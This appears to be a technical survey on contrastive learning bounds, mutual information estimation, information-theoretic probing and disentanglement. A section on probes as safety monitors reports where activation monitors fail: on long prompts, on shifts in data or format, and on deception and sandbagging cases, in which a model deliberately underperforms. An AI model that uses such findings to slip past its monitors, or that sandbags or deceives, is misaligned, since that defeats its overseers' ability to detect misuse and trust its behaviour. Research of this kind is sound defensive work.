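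An upper bound can rise while the quantity it limits stays the same, so Ash and colleagues also constructed an example in which the trade-off actually occurs. One representation merges the classes in pairs. Another separates all the classes but gives members of the same class vectors of slightly different lengths. With few negatives, the merged representation has the lower loss, because a training example rarely contains both classes of a pair. With more negatives, the separating representation has the lower loss. With very many, almost every example contains a collision, and the differences in length raise the separating representation's loss above that of the merged one.

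The text experiments roughly matched the theory. On the Wikipedia sentences, accuracy rose steeply up to about 50 negatives, then peaked and declined slightly, and the best k grew slowly with the number of classes. Using labels to remove collisions raised accuracy by about 1.5% with 200 classes. The image experiments did not match the theory. On photographs of house numbers, with positives drawn from the anchor's class as the theory assumes, nearly every combination of k and batch size gave the same accuracy. With the usual augmentations, accuracy tended to rise with both k and batch size.

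### The ideal representation

Awasthi, Dikkala and Kamath (2022), in *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt In Contrastive Learning?*, directly worked out which representation minimizes the loss. They assumed equally common classes that don't overlap and vectors of length 1.

First, they showed that giving every member of a class the same, suitably chosen vector never raises the loss, so we need to consider only N class vectors u₁, …, u_N. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, so the average inner product between different class vectors is at least −1/(N − 1). By convexity, the loss is lowest when every pair has this inner product. The class vectors are then equally spaced, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron when N = 4. This arrangement is the same for every k, so the classification loss of the ideal representation does not depend on k. Collisions still add to the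 contrastive loss, but they don't change which representation minimizes it.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, which also drew positives from the anchor's class, accuracy rose steadily as the number of negatives, k, increased from 1 to 512. With ten classes and 512 negatives, the multiplier in the bound of Ash and colleagues is about 5 × 10²². The bound is vacuous at that size, so its growth is not evidence about accuracy. Awasthi and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the different scales of the two losses. With N classes, the classification loss of even a useless, constant representation is at most log N, while the contrastive loss grows roughly as log k even for the ideal representation. For the logistic loss, they proved another bound with a multiplier that doesn't increase with k.

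Their theorem describes an exact minimum, which real training may not reach. On CIFAR-100, the average cosine between class averages was 0.003, close to the predicted −0.01, but a typical image's vector was about 42° from its class average, so the classes had not collapsed to points. Too many negatives might therefore still hurt because of the optimizer, the architecture or the finite sample. Awasthi and colleagues note that the declines in earlier experiments were only 1–2% and may be noise. The original bound gave practitioners little reason to reduce the number of negatives.

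For unequal classes, they conjectured that the ideal representation's classification loss never rises with k. In their simulations, 22 of 28 curves fell throughout, and they attribute the other 6 to numerical imprecision. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute the ideal arrangement for unequal classes by convex optimization. Each class still collapses to a point, but the angles between classes depend on their proportions. When one class is common enough and the others are equally rare, all the rare classes collapse into a single vector, so no classifier can tell them apart. The paper's proven threshold for this collapse depends on k, the number of negatives, so k may matter again when classes are unequal.

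Nguyen and colleagues state their results without assuming that the anchor and the positive are independent draws from a class. A small example suggests that some such assumption is necessary. In it, there are two classes with two images each, and the positive is a copy of the anchor. With one negative and the logistic loss, two opposite vectors, one per class, give a loss of 0.41 nats, while four equally spaced vectors, one per image, give 0.35. The second loss is lower because the vectors separate individual images regardless of class. Real contrastive training is closer to this example, because its positives are usually augmentations of a single image.

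### The hypercube example

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, show how badly this can turn out. Each of their inputs is a list of 50 numbers, all either +1 or −1, and its label is the sign of a weighted sum of the first ten. An augmentation leaves those ten unchanged and multiplies the other 40 by a random factor between 0 and 1. This seems ideal because it changes only the numbers that don't affect the label.

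| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy of a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed, "perfect" | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed, "spurious" | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Two representations reach the same minimal loss, but one allows perfect classification and the other is no better than guessing. The linear model has the worst loss in the table but is almost perfectly accurate. The two trained networks differ by 0.001 in loss and by 15 percentage points in accuracy, although Saunshi and colleagues chose the weight decay strength to maximize accuracy.

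The spurious representation is possible because augmentations of different inputs never overlap. Taking the sign of each number recovers the original input, so a flexible function can identify the input and then assign it any vector. A linear function cannot take signs, so to give similar vectors to two augmentations of the same input, it has to put little weight on the 40 numbers whose size varies, which leaves the ten that determine the label.

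### Why some bounds must ignore the answer

The same argument rules out a family of bounds that limit classification error using only the contrastive loss, the data, the augmentations and the number of dimensions d. They don't depend on the function class, which is the set of functions that the chosen architecture can represent. Saunshi and colleagues prove that any such bound is vacuous when augmentations of different inputs don't overlap. The proof for M equally likely inputs, half with each label, goes as follows.

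1. Replace the vectors of all augmentations of an input with their average. By convexity, this cannot raise the loss, and each input now has one vector.
2. Shuffle the vectors among the inputs. The loss is an average over all pairs of inputs, so it stays the same. This step needs augmentations that don't overlap, because otherwise one augmentation might have to receive two different vectors.
3. Count the labellings. Shuffling can match the vectors with roughly 2^M different balanced labellings, but linear classifiers in d dimensions can produce only about M^d. When M is much larger than d log M, some shuffle puts the true labels far from anything a linear classifier can produce.

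For every representation, there is therefore another with an equal or lower contrastive loss and an error of at least 1/2 − O(√(d log M / M)). An error bound that increases with the contrastive loss must be at least this high for the original representation too, so it cannot show that a good representation has low error. For the hypercube, M is 2⁵⁰, and with 20 dimensions this lower limit on the error is within about a millionth of 50%. More data would not help, because the argument already uses the loss over all possible inputs.

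A bound that accounts for the function class can be better. Saunshi and colleagues prove one for a variant of the contrastive loss in the simplest hypercube problem, where the label is the first number. They show that a linear representation's error is at most 320 times the gap between its loss and the best linear loss. The factor is large, but the bound is zero for the best linear representation, even though nonlinear ones have lower losses.

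Earlier theorists had tried to avoid the problem by assuming some overlap. HaoChen and colleagues, for example, assumed that the augmentations of images in a class form a well-connected network. Saunshi and colleagues tested for overlap on CIFAR-10 by training a classifier to identify which of 5,000 images from one class had produced a given augmentation. The classifier was right more than 99.5% of the time, so the overlap is very small. With so little overlap, the bound of HaoChen and colleagues is non-vacuous only for a representation whose loss is extremely close to the minimum.

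This shows that bad minimizers exist but leaves open whether training finds them. With the standard SimCLR augmentations, three different architectures showed a similar relation between loss and accuracy, so the loss was a reasonable guide to accuracy. That similarity disappeared when Saunshi and colleagues replaced 16 pixels of each augmented image with a code identifying the original. Two of the architectures, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, reached much lower losses than the third, a convolutional ResNet, but classified almost at random. The code did not affect the ResNet, which classified well despite its higher loss. On news articles, a model that averages word vectors reached about 90% accuracy, while a transformer with a lower contrastive loss did worse.

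These results also affect how to interpret a failed linear probe. A spurious representation may give every input its own vector, in which case a sufficiently flexible classifier could still recover the label. The linear probe's failure is therefore not evidence that the information is missing.

### Bounds on the number of comparisons

*Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning* (Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues, 2023) defends classical PAC theory. It derives how many labelled comparisons of the form "x is closer to y than to z" a learner needs to predict new ones. For n data points represented by d-dimensional vectors and a fixed target error, the number is of order min(nd, n²), whatever the distribution of comparisons. As the target error ε shrinks, the number grows as 1/ε if some arrangement of vectors fits every comparison, and as 1/ε² otherwise, up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000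 images and 512 dimensions, nd is about 5 million, while there are roughly 500 billion possible comparisons.

The proof bounds the VC dimension. The learner assigns d coordinates to each of n points, so it chooses nd numbers. The outcome of each comparison depends on the sign of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² − ‖f(x) − f(z)‖², which is a quadratic polynomial in those numbers. A 1968 theorem by Warren implies that m such polynomials have at most (8em/nd)^(nd) sign patterns. Shattering m comparisons requires 2^m patterns, which is impossible once m exceeds about 7.3nd.

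The bound doesn't depend on the size of the network, because a network with any number of parameters still maps n fixed points to n vectors. It therefore avoids the problem that makes parameter-counting bounds vacuous. But n has to count every point that can appear in a comparison. To cover unlimited new images, Alon and colleagues suggest grouping the images into a small number of clusters and letting n count the clusters, which assumes that such clusters exist.

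They tested the theory by training ResNet-18 networks on between 100 and 10,000 comparisons. When positives came from the anchor's class, the gap between training and test error hardly depended on d, as they predict when positives are much closer to the anchor than negatives are. In another experiment they also varied n, and the predicted and measured errors followed the same trends and differed by at most a factor of two.

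The absolute values are less convincing. Alon and colleagues take a constant of 320 from a textbook and write the required number of comparisons as m ≈ 320n/ε². But they compare their experiments with ε ≈ √(n/(320m)), which is 320 times smaller than the error that formula implies. For 1,000 points and 10,000 comparisons, the first formula gives an error of 5.7, which is vacuous, and the second gives 0.018. The experiments therefore support the bound as a scaling law, which makes it informative here, but they don't show that its guaranteed value is non-vacuous.

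This also does not answer Saunshi and colleagues, because the two theorems concern different errors. Alon and colleagues bound mistakes on new comparisons, and the spurious hypercube representation makes very few of them. It places augmentations of the same input together, as contrastive training requires, but a linear classifier still cannot predict the label from it.

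## Mutual information in representation learning and probing

Some researchers interpret the contrastive loss as an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = E[ log ( p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ) ] = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The entropy H(Y) is the average of −log p(y), and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. Base-2 logarithms give these quantities in bits, and natural logarithms give them in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, an X that determines Y has 1 bit of information about it, and an independent X has none.

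The data-processing inequality limits what any computation can do to information. For every function g,

I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

Applying a function g to X can destroy information about Y but cannot create any. If g is invertible, g(X) carries as much information about Y as X does, because X can be recovered from g(X). The inequality holds for every distribution and every function, so it applies to every layer of every network. But it doesn't account for how hard it is to work out Y from g(X), which matters a great deal when training or probing a representation.

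### Training by maximizing information

In 1988, Linsker proposed the InfoMax principle, which is to choose the representation that has the most information about the input, perhaps within some constraints. In recent versions, researchers take two views of each example, such as the two halves of an image, and train encoders to maximize the estimated mutual information between the two representations.

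The most common estimate comes from a batch of K pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). A critic f, usually a small network or a simple formula, scores how well an x and a y fit together, as the inner product does in the contrastive loss. The estimate is log K minus that loss, with the K items in the batch as the candidates. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, proved that if the pairs are drawn independently of one another, the estimate's expected value never exceeds the true mutual information. The estimate also cannot exceed log K, because the loss cannot be negative. For K = 4,096, this limit is 8.3 nats, or 12 bits, so even a perfect critic gives an estimate of at most 12 bits when two views share 100 bits of information.

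Other estimators avoid this ceiling but have high variance, because they include an average of exp(f) that rare, very large values can dominate. Poole and colleagues constructed a family of estimators between these two kinds, with a ceiling of log(K/α) for a chosen α between 0 and 1. A smaller α raises the ceiling but also increases the variance.

No cleverer formula can fully escape this problem. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that takes N independent pairs and returns a number that is below the true mutual information with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. They proved that for N ≥ 50 this number is, with probability at least 96%, no more than

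2 ln N + 5 nats.

With a million pairs, the limit is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion pairs.

The proof relies on the birthday problem. For discrete variables, I(X;Y) is at most H(X), so a lower bound on information is also a lower bound on entropy. If a sample of N items contains no repeats, the true distribution may have very high entropy. But a uniform distribution over a few dozen times N² values would usually give no repeats either, and its entropy is only 2 ln N plus a constant. A method whose lower bound is guaranteed for every distribution cannot return more than this, because the sample could have come from the uniform distribution. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes from this limit that the required sample size grows exponentially with the information. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in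 Belghazi and colleagues' proof that their neural estimator, MINE, needs only a polynomial number of samples.

The theorem rules out only guaranteed lower bounds that make no assumptions about the data. Estimates without a guarantee can still be useful, and McAllester and Stratos propose one that subtracts one estimated entropy from another. The limit also matters only when the information is large. A label with 1,000 classes has an entropy of at most 6.9 nats, so a moderate sample can be enough to measure how much information a representation contains about the label.

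### Equal information, unequal representations

*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) gives strong evidence that methods such as contrastive training do not work mainly by maximizing information. If they did, these limits would be a serious obstacle to representation learning. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues split MNIST digits into top and bottom halves, trained an encoder for each half to maximize the estimated information between the two representations, and fitted a linear classifier to the representation of the top half. A linear classifier trained on the raw pixels of the top half reached about 85% accuracy, and ordinary networks trained on labels reached about 94%.

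In their first experiment, the encoders were invertible by design. Every setting of the weights therefore gave the same mutual information, the maximum possible, so training could not increase it. Yet both the estimate of mutual information and the classification accuracy rose during training. The improvement must have come from the estimator's biases.

Tschannen and colleagues then trained an encoder of the same invertible design to make linear classification as hard as possible. Accuracy fell well below that on raw pixels, although the mutual information was still maximal. They compare this to a lossless file format such as PNG, which preserves every pixel but produces a stream of bits that would probably be harder to classify linearly.

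They also tried encoders that could discard information. They initialized these encoders close to the identity function, which keeps everything, and added the same random noise to both halves of each image. An encoder that maximized mutual information would preserve the noise, because the halves share it. During training, however, accuracy rose while the encoders became steadily harder to invert, which suggests that they were suppressing much of the noise.

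Tschannen and colleagues found that more flexible critics gave worse representations. The InfoMax account predicts the reverse, because a more flexible critic gives a tighter bound on the information. With a small neural network as the critic, one of their two estimators gave its highest value, but the representation barely beat raw pixels. A bilinear critic, xᵀWy, gave the lowest value and the best accuracy. In a final experiment, they trained convolutional and fully connected encoders to the same estimated information, either 2 or 4 nats. The convolutional encoders were clearly more accurate, although the two designs did equally well when trained on labels.

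These were small experiments on half-digits, judged only by linear classifiers. But the main point holds for any dataset, because an invertible encoder maximizes mutual information whether its representation is good or bad. The shuffled representations of Saunshi and colleagues showed the same weakness in the contrastive loss. Mutual information is even less selective, because it is the same for any two invertible encoders.

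Tschannen and colleagues suggest that metric learning explains the success of contrastive methods better than mutual information does. When both views share an encoder and the critic is an inner product, the contrastive estimate is equivalent to an existing metric-learning loss, which places similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart. On this view, a simple critic helps because it forces the encoder to arrange the data in a simple geometry. This view also explains why negatives from the same image or speaker sometimes work well. Such negatives are not independent, so the estimate may no longer be a lower bound on the mutual information, but they make the comparison harder and more instructive.

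### The information bottleneck

A second theory reverses the InfoMax advice. Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 1999: a good representation T of an input X should have a lot of information about the label Y and as little as possible about everything else in X. For a chosen β, it minimizes

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, argued that ordinary training finds such representations without an explicit objective for them. They trained small networks on 4,096 possible inputs of 12 binary digits each and tracked how much information every layer carried about the input and the label. In a short first phase, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer second phase, they appeared to lose information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to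 the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a few examples at a time, and proposed that the compression explains why deep networks generalize.

*On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) challenged each part of this account. The original networks mostly used tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and +1. The compression phase disappeared when Saxe and colleagues used ReLU units, which are more common and whose outputs have no upper limit. Compression still occurred in tanh networks trained on the whole dataset at every step, so it did not require random updates. For linear networks, they could calculate both information and generalization, and they found some that generalized well without compressing.

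Much of the trouble comes from how mutual information is measured. A trained network is usually deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations. If 4,096 equally likely inputs all get different activations, a layer has exactly 12 bits of information about the input before, during and after training. If the inputs are continuous, the information is typically infinite. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby obtained values that changed during training by dividing the range of each unit's output into 30 intervals and recording only the interval.

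If a unit's outputs range from −1 to 1 and are sorted into 30 equal intervals, the two outermost intervals contain every output beyond ±0.933, which corresponds to a total input beyond ±1.68. If the unit's weights double, every total that was previously beyond ±0.84 also falls into these two intervals. A unit whose outputs are spread evenly over the 30 intervals has 4.9 bits of recorded information. As its weights grow, this figure can fall towards 1 bit even though the unit never gives two different inputs the same output. The compression therefore depends on how coarsely the researcher rounds the outputs. Poole and colleagues cite Saxe's work as evidence that an estimator's settings can change the scientific conclusion.

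Later work supported parts of the theory. Chelombiev and colleagues (2019) used intervals that adapt to each layer's activity and found some compression in networks whose units don't saturate. But the amount varied greatly between random starting points, and only compression in the last layer correlated with generalization. Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) added noise inside the network, which makes the information finite and meaningful. They found that compression, when it occurred, came from inputs of the same class clustering together, and that the rounded estimates for deterministic networks measure this clustering rather than mutual information. Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) proved generalization bounds that improve as a layer keeps less information about the input beyond the label. These bounds are vacuous when that information is infinite, so they need noise, rounding or a finite set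 of inputs.

The claim that all deep networks go through a compression phase, and generalize because of it, has not held up. The bottleneck is still useful as a training objective for networks with deliberately added noise. The distribution p(t|x) is known for these networks, and Poole and colleagues explain how it gives an upper bound on I(X;T) that training can minimize. Researchers have used this to remove information about protected attributes, such as a person's sex, from representations.

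### What a probe can show

Probing starts with a network that somebody has already trained. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define it as the estimation of I(T;R), where R is a representation and T is a property such as a word's part of speech. Their main example is BERT, a language model that gives every word a vector that depends on the whole sentence. They assume that BERT never gives two different words or contexts exactly the same vector, which is mild if one ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. BERT is then invertible, and for a sentence S the data-processing inequality gives

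I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S).

All the terms are therefore equal. BERT's representation has exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence, and so does the output of any other invertible network, including one with random weights. High probe accuracy cannot show that the network added information. BERT's weights contain knowledge of language, but mutual information does not measure it, because the definition assumes an observer who already knows the full joint distribution of sentences and tags.

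The same definition implies that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. A probe q that predicts T from R gives the lower bound

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − (average loss of q),

and a better probe makes it tighter. On this view, asking whether the representation contains the property or the probe merely learned the task is a false choice.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In English, fastText vectors reduced the uncertainty about a word's part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.39, and BERT's reduced it to 0.23. The difference was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. On part of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only 5 of 11 languages. On labels that describe the grammatical relation between two words, it did better in all 11, but by at most 12%.

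In the other six languages, BERT's estimated information about parts of speech was lower than fastText's. The true value cannot be lower, because BERT's vector determines the word, and the word determines the fastText vector. The estimates were wrong because this inequality describes perfect probes, while real probes learn from limited data and may fail to find the necessary function. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should find a rigorous way to define how easy the information is to extract.

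### Measuring ease of extraction

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already proposed a practical test. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 parts of speech in their dataset, then trained a probe to predict these tags. Since the tags are arbitrary, a probe can succeed only by memorizing them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

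On ELMo, an earlier language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3%. On random tags they scored 71.2% and 92.8%, so the linear probe was far more selective. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut the second probe's accuracy on random tags to 80.6% and left its accuracy on real tags almost unchanged. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably make probes more selective.

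Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalizes memorization, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. It tested a method that probes a language model through prompts. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although another test indicated the opposite. A representation that makes words easy to identify also makes random tags easier to learn, so control accuracy depends partly on the representation. Control tasks are still used as a baseline, and Barez and colleagues recommend them in their 2026 survey to check whether high accuracy merely reflects the probe's capacity.

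Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. In the online version of the code, she sends the first 0.1% of the labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on these labels, starting from the same random seed, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With C classes and a first block of t₁ labels, the total is

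t₁ log₂ C − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | its representations, probe trained on earlier blocks).

If the property is easy to extract, the probe learns it from few labels and the rest of the message is short. In a second version, the message explicitly includes the probe, which adds a length equal to the divergence between a distribution over the probe's weights and a prior. The same divergence appears in PAC-Bayes bounds.

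| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Online code length, real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

For layer 1, accuracy on real and random tags differs by less than 6 percentage points, but the code for random tags is more than five times as long. For layer 0, accuracy is higher on random tags, but their code is still longer, which correctly indicates that the real tags are easier. Code length also stayed stable when Voita and Titov changed the size of the probe. However, layer 1 is best for parts of speech by code length, whereas Hewitt and Liang found higher selectivity in layer 2, because words are harder to identify from that layer. Code length seems the more direct measure of how accessible a property is.

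Xu and colleagues give the most general definition of accessibility in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Their example is an intercepted message in a cipher. It has a lot of mutual information with the enemy's plans, but none that a reader without the key can use. They therefore fix a family V of predictors that the observer can run and define

I_V(X→Y) = (lowest average loss in V without X) − (lowest average loss in V with X).

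If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For a smaller V, computation can create usable information. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally often +1 or −1, and the label is their product. The best linear classifier on x₁ and x₂ does no better than chance, so the linearly usable information is zero. If a layer computes x₁x₂, the linearly usable information rises to 1 bit. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it, the layer creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

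Usable information therefore makes it meaningful again to claim that a layer has made a property available. It also avoids the exponential sample sizes of McAllester and Stratos, since Xu and colleagues prove PAC-style guarantees for estimating it when V is not too rich. However, its value depends on the choice of V, and a high value doesn't show that the rest of the network uses the property. The usual estimation procedure also assumes that the predictor's training data and the held-out data come from the same distribution, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, and this limitation matters for safety.

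### Probes as safety monitors

AI developers now use probes to detect dangerous requests and behaviour while a model is running. Because a model computes its activations from text, the data-processing inequality implies that the activations contain no more information about misbehaviour than the full text. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested how much this matters in practice. Their monitors predicted whether a user's hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the model's original activations, and others used activations from the same model rereading the exchange in a different format, with an added system prompt, or in paraphrase.

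The measure was AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across four models, monitors scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on the original activations, between 0.95 and 0.97 on verbatim rereadings, and between 0.87 and 0.91 on paraphrases. The original activations beat the best alternative by at most 0.014. This fits the inequality, since a verbatim transcript preserves the information and the same model can process it again. But the inequality would also have allowed a large advantage for the original activations, because it does not determine how much a trained monitor can extract. The original activations had a larger advantage on cases where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour.

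A monitor may need far fewer labelled examples than the millions that the general VC theorem requires for a linear probe. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained useful spam detectors on Gemma-2-9b, an open language model, with 1,750 negative examples and one to ten positive ones. They acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for modern language models, so the result may not carry over to subtle misbehaviour. It still confirms that the number of activations is a poor guide to how much data a probe needs.

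In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger probe, with about 350,000 parameters, on just over a million labelled passages from conversations with an AI agent. If the probe's VC dimension grows like p log p, where p is the number of parameters, the dimension is several million and the resulting bound is vacuous. With a threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in held-out conversations.

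A held-out test gives a much better guarantee than the VC bound, but only for similar data. If the 25,004 harmful test passages were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would imply, with 95% confidence, that the probe detects at least 92.3% of new harmful passages from the same source. The real margin is somewhat wider because many passages come from the same conversation. On isolated harmful requests from an outside benchmark, the probe detected only 78.7% at the same threshold.

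The change can be much larger. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their test set included prompts close to a million tokens long, with a harmful request placed before, after or within a large body of harmless code. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained deception probes on one dataset and tested them on three others, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. It then trained new probes on each of those three datasets to measure how well a probe could do there.

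| Monitor and measure | Training and test data alike | Training and test data different |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-misuse probe of Alfano and colleagues, detection rate | 93.1% | 78.7% (isolated requests) |
| Gemini attention probe trained on short prompts, detection rate | 90.0% (short attacks) | 12.1% (long attacks) |
| Deception probe, insider trading (confirming), AUROC | 0.936 | 0.874 |
| Deception probe, insider trading (reporting), AUROC | 0.950 | 0.706 |
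| Deception probe, sandbagging, AUROC | 0.869 | 0.606 |

In the deception results, probes trained on the target data did well, so the activations contained linearly usable information about deception. Missing information therefore does not explain why probes trained on other data failed. They failed because they had learned a direction that worked only on their own training data. Measuring usable information on the target data would have given a high value without revealing that these probes would fail.

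Several studies identify what probes learn instead. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes that supposedly detect whether a model is being tested or used in earnest. The probes classified over 94% of ordinary requests as tests when the requests were written in the style of a benchmark. New probes succeeded when trained on data balanced so that format didn't predict the label. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The same probes ranked prompts about as well on later versions of a model as on the original, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35°. However, a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another.

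Learning theory does have a bound for this situation. Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, showed that, for a class H of classifiers, a classifier's error on new data is at most the sum of three terms: its error on the original data, the combined error of the best single classifier for both datasets, and

max over h, h′ in H of | Pr_original[h ≠ h′] − Pr_new[h ≠ h′] |.

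Suppose a linear classifier can perfectly separate the two datasets, as may happen when one consists of benchmark questions and the other of casual requests. Let h label everything 1, and let h′ label the original data 1 and the new data 0. They never disagree on the original data and always disagree on the new data, so this term equals 1 and the bound is vacuous. Such separation is easy because activations have thousands of dimensions, and it is harmless if the probe ignores the difference between the datasets. The bound therefore cannot distinguish the failures above from cases where the probe works on the new data.

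Some probes do generalize. *Legible Failures* (2026) used a probe to detect when a model mixes up which item belongs with which in its prompt. The probe stayed fixed while the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. On all six models, it outperformed the model's own confidence under each change, by 0.100 on average. OpenAI's *Investigating task specific prompts and sparse autoencoders* reports that asking a model a question about the text and then probing its activations works better than either method alone and generalizes well, but takes more computation. None of the bounds above would have predicted which monitors generalize.

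One response is to use several specialized probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) found that a single deception probe improved AUROC by 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. A probe with a high AUROC can still be a weak monitor, because developers can tolerate very few false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% at one that flagged 1%.

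Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes failed on long prompts because they average over all the tokens, so a short harmful request has little effect on the score. When they took the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens instead, the share of long attacks that the probe missed fell from 88% to 3%, without any long prompts in training. Training the original design on long prompts reduced the share to 1.3% but took 22 times as much compute. These experiments informed the probes that Google now uses with Gemini. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind first run a probe that uses little compute and send only some cases to a language model that uses more. Kramár and colleagues found that this combination made fewer errors than either part alone, but they caution that their techniques do not significantly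 reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

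## The impossibility theorem for unsupervised disentanglement

A probe can find only properties that researchers have already labelled. Unsupervised disentanglement aims to train a network, without labels, to give each underlying factor of the data its own coordinate in the representation. For pictures of faces, one coordinate might hold head direction and another hair length. Researchers could then read each factor directly, or change one without disturbing the others. A 2018 theorem showed that no method can do this for all data without further assumptions. Interpretability researchers now apply similar arguments to explanations of trained networks.

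### Why a rotation leaves no trace

Suppose that two independent factors generate every image x through some function g, so that x = g(z₁, z₂). Let z₁ be the size of a square and z₂ its brightness, each on a scale that makes it a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

It depends only on the distance from the origin, so it looks the same from every angle. Now rotate the coordinates by 45°:

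u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. A second generator that undoes the rotation and then applies g produces exactly the same images with the same frequencies. But each of its factors mixes size and brightness. Raising u₂ makes the square larger and brighter, and raising u₁ makes it larger and dimmer. Even with infinitely many images, we could not tell which pair of factors is the true one.

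Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameters always produce different data distributions. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a simple example of a model that is not identifiable. A simulated coin lands heads when a Gaussian variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ is at least zero. The probability of heads depends only on μ/σ, so no number of tosses can determine μ. Disentanglement researchers accept ambiguity about the order and scale of the factors, because reordering or rescaling the factors does not mix them.

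If the generator is linear, only Gaussian factors cause this problem. Two uniform factors fill a square, and a 45° rotation turns it into a diamond. The diamond's coordinates are dependent, because when one is at its maximum the other must be in the middle of its range. Mixing independent variables generally makes them look more Gaussian, so independent component analysis (ICA) searches for the directions in which the data look least Gaussian. It recovers the factors up to order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian.

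*On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that unrestricted nonlinear generators always allow infinitely many solutions. For example, a person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height, so height and this percentile are valid independent components. But weight and a person's height percentile among people of the same weight are equally valid. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that independence alone would let any observed variable count as a component.

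### The theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, applied this reasoning to disentanglement. Let z have d > 1 independent coordinates and a density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but

∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere.

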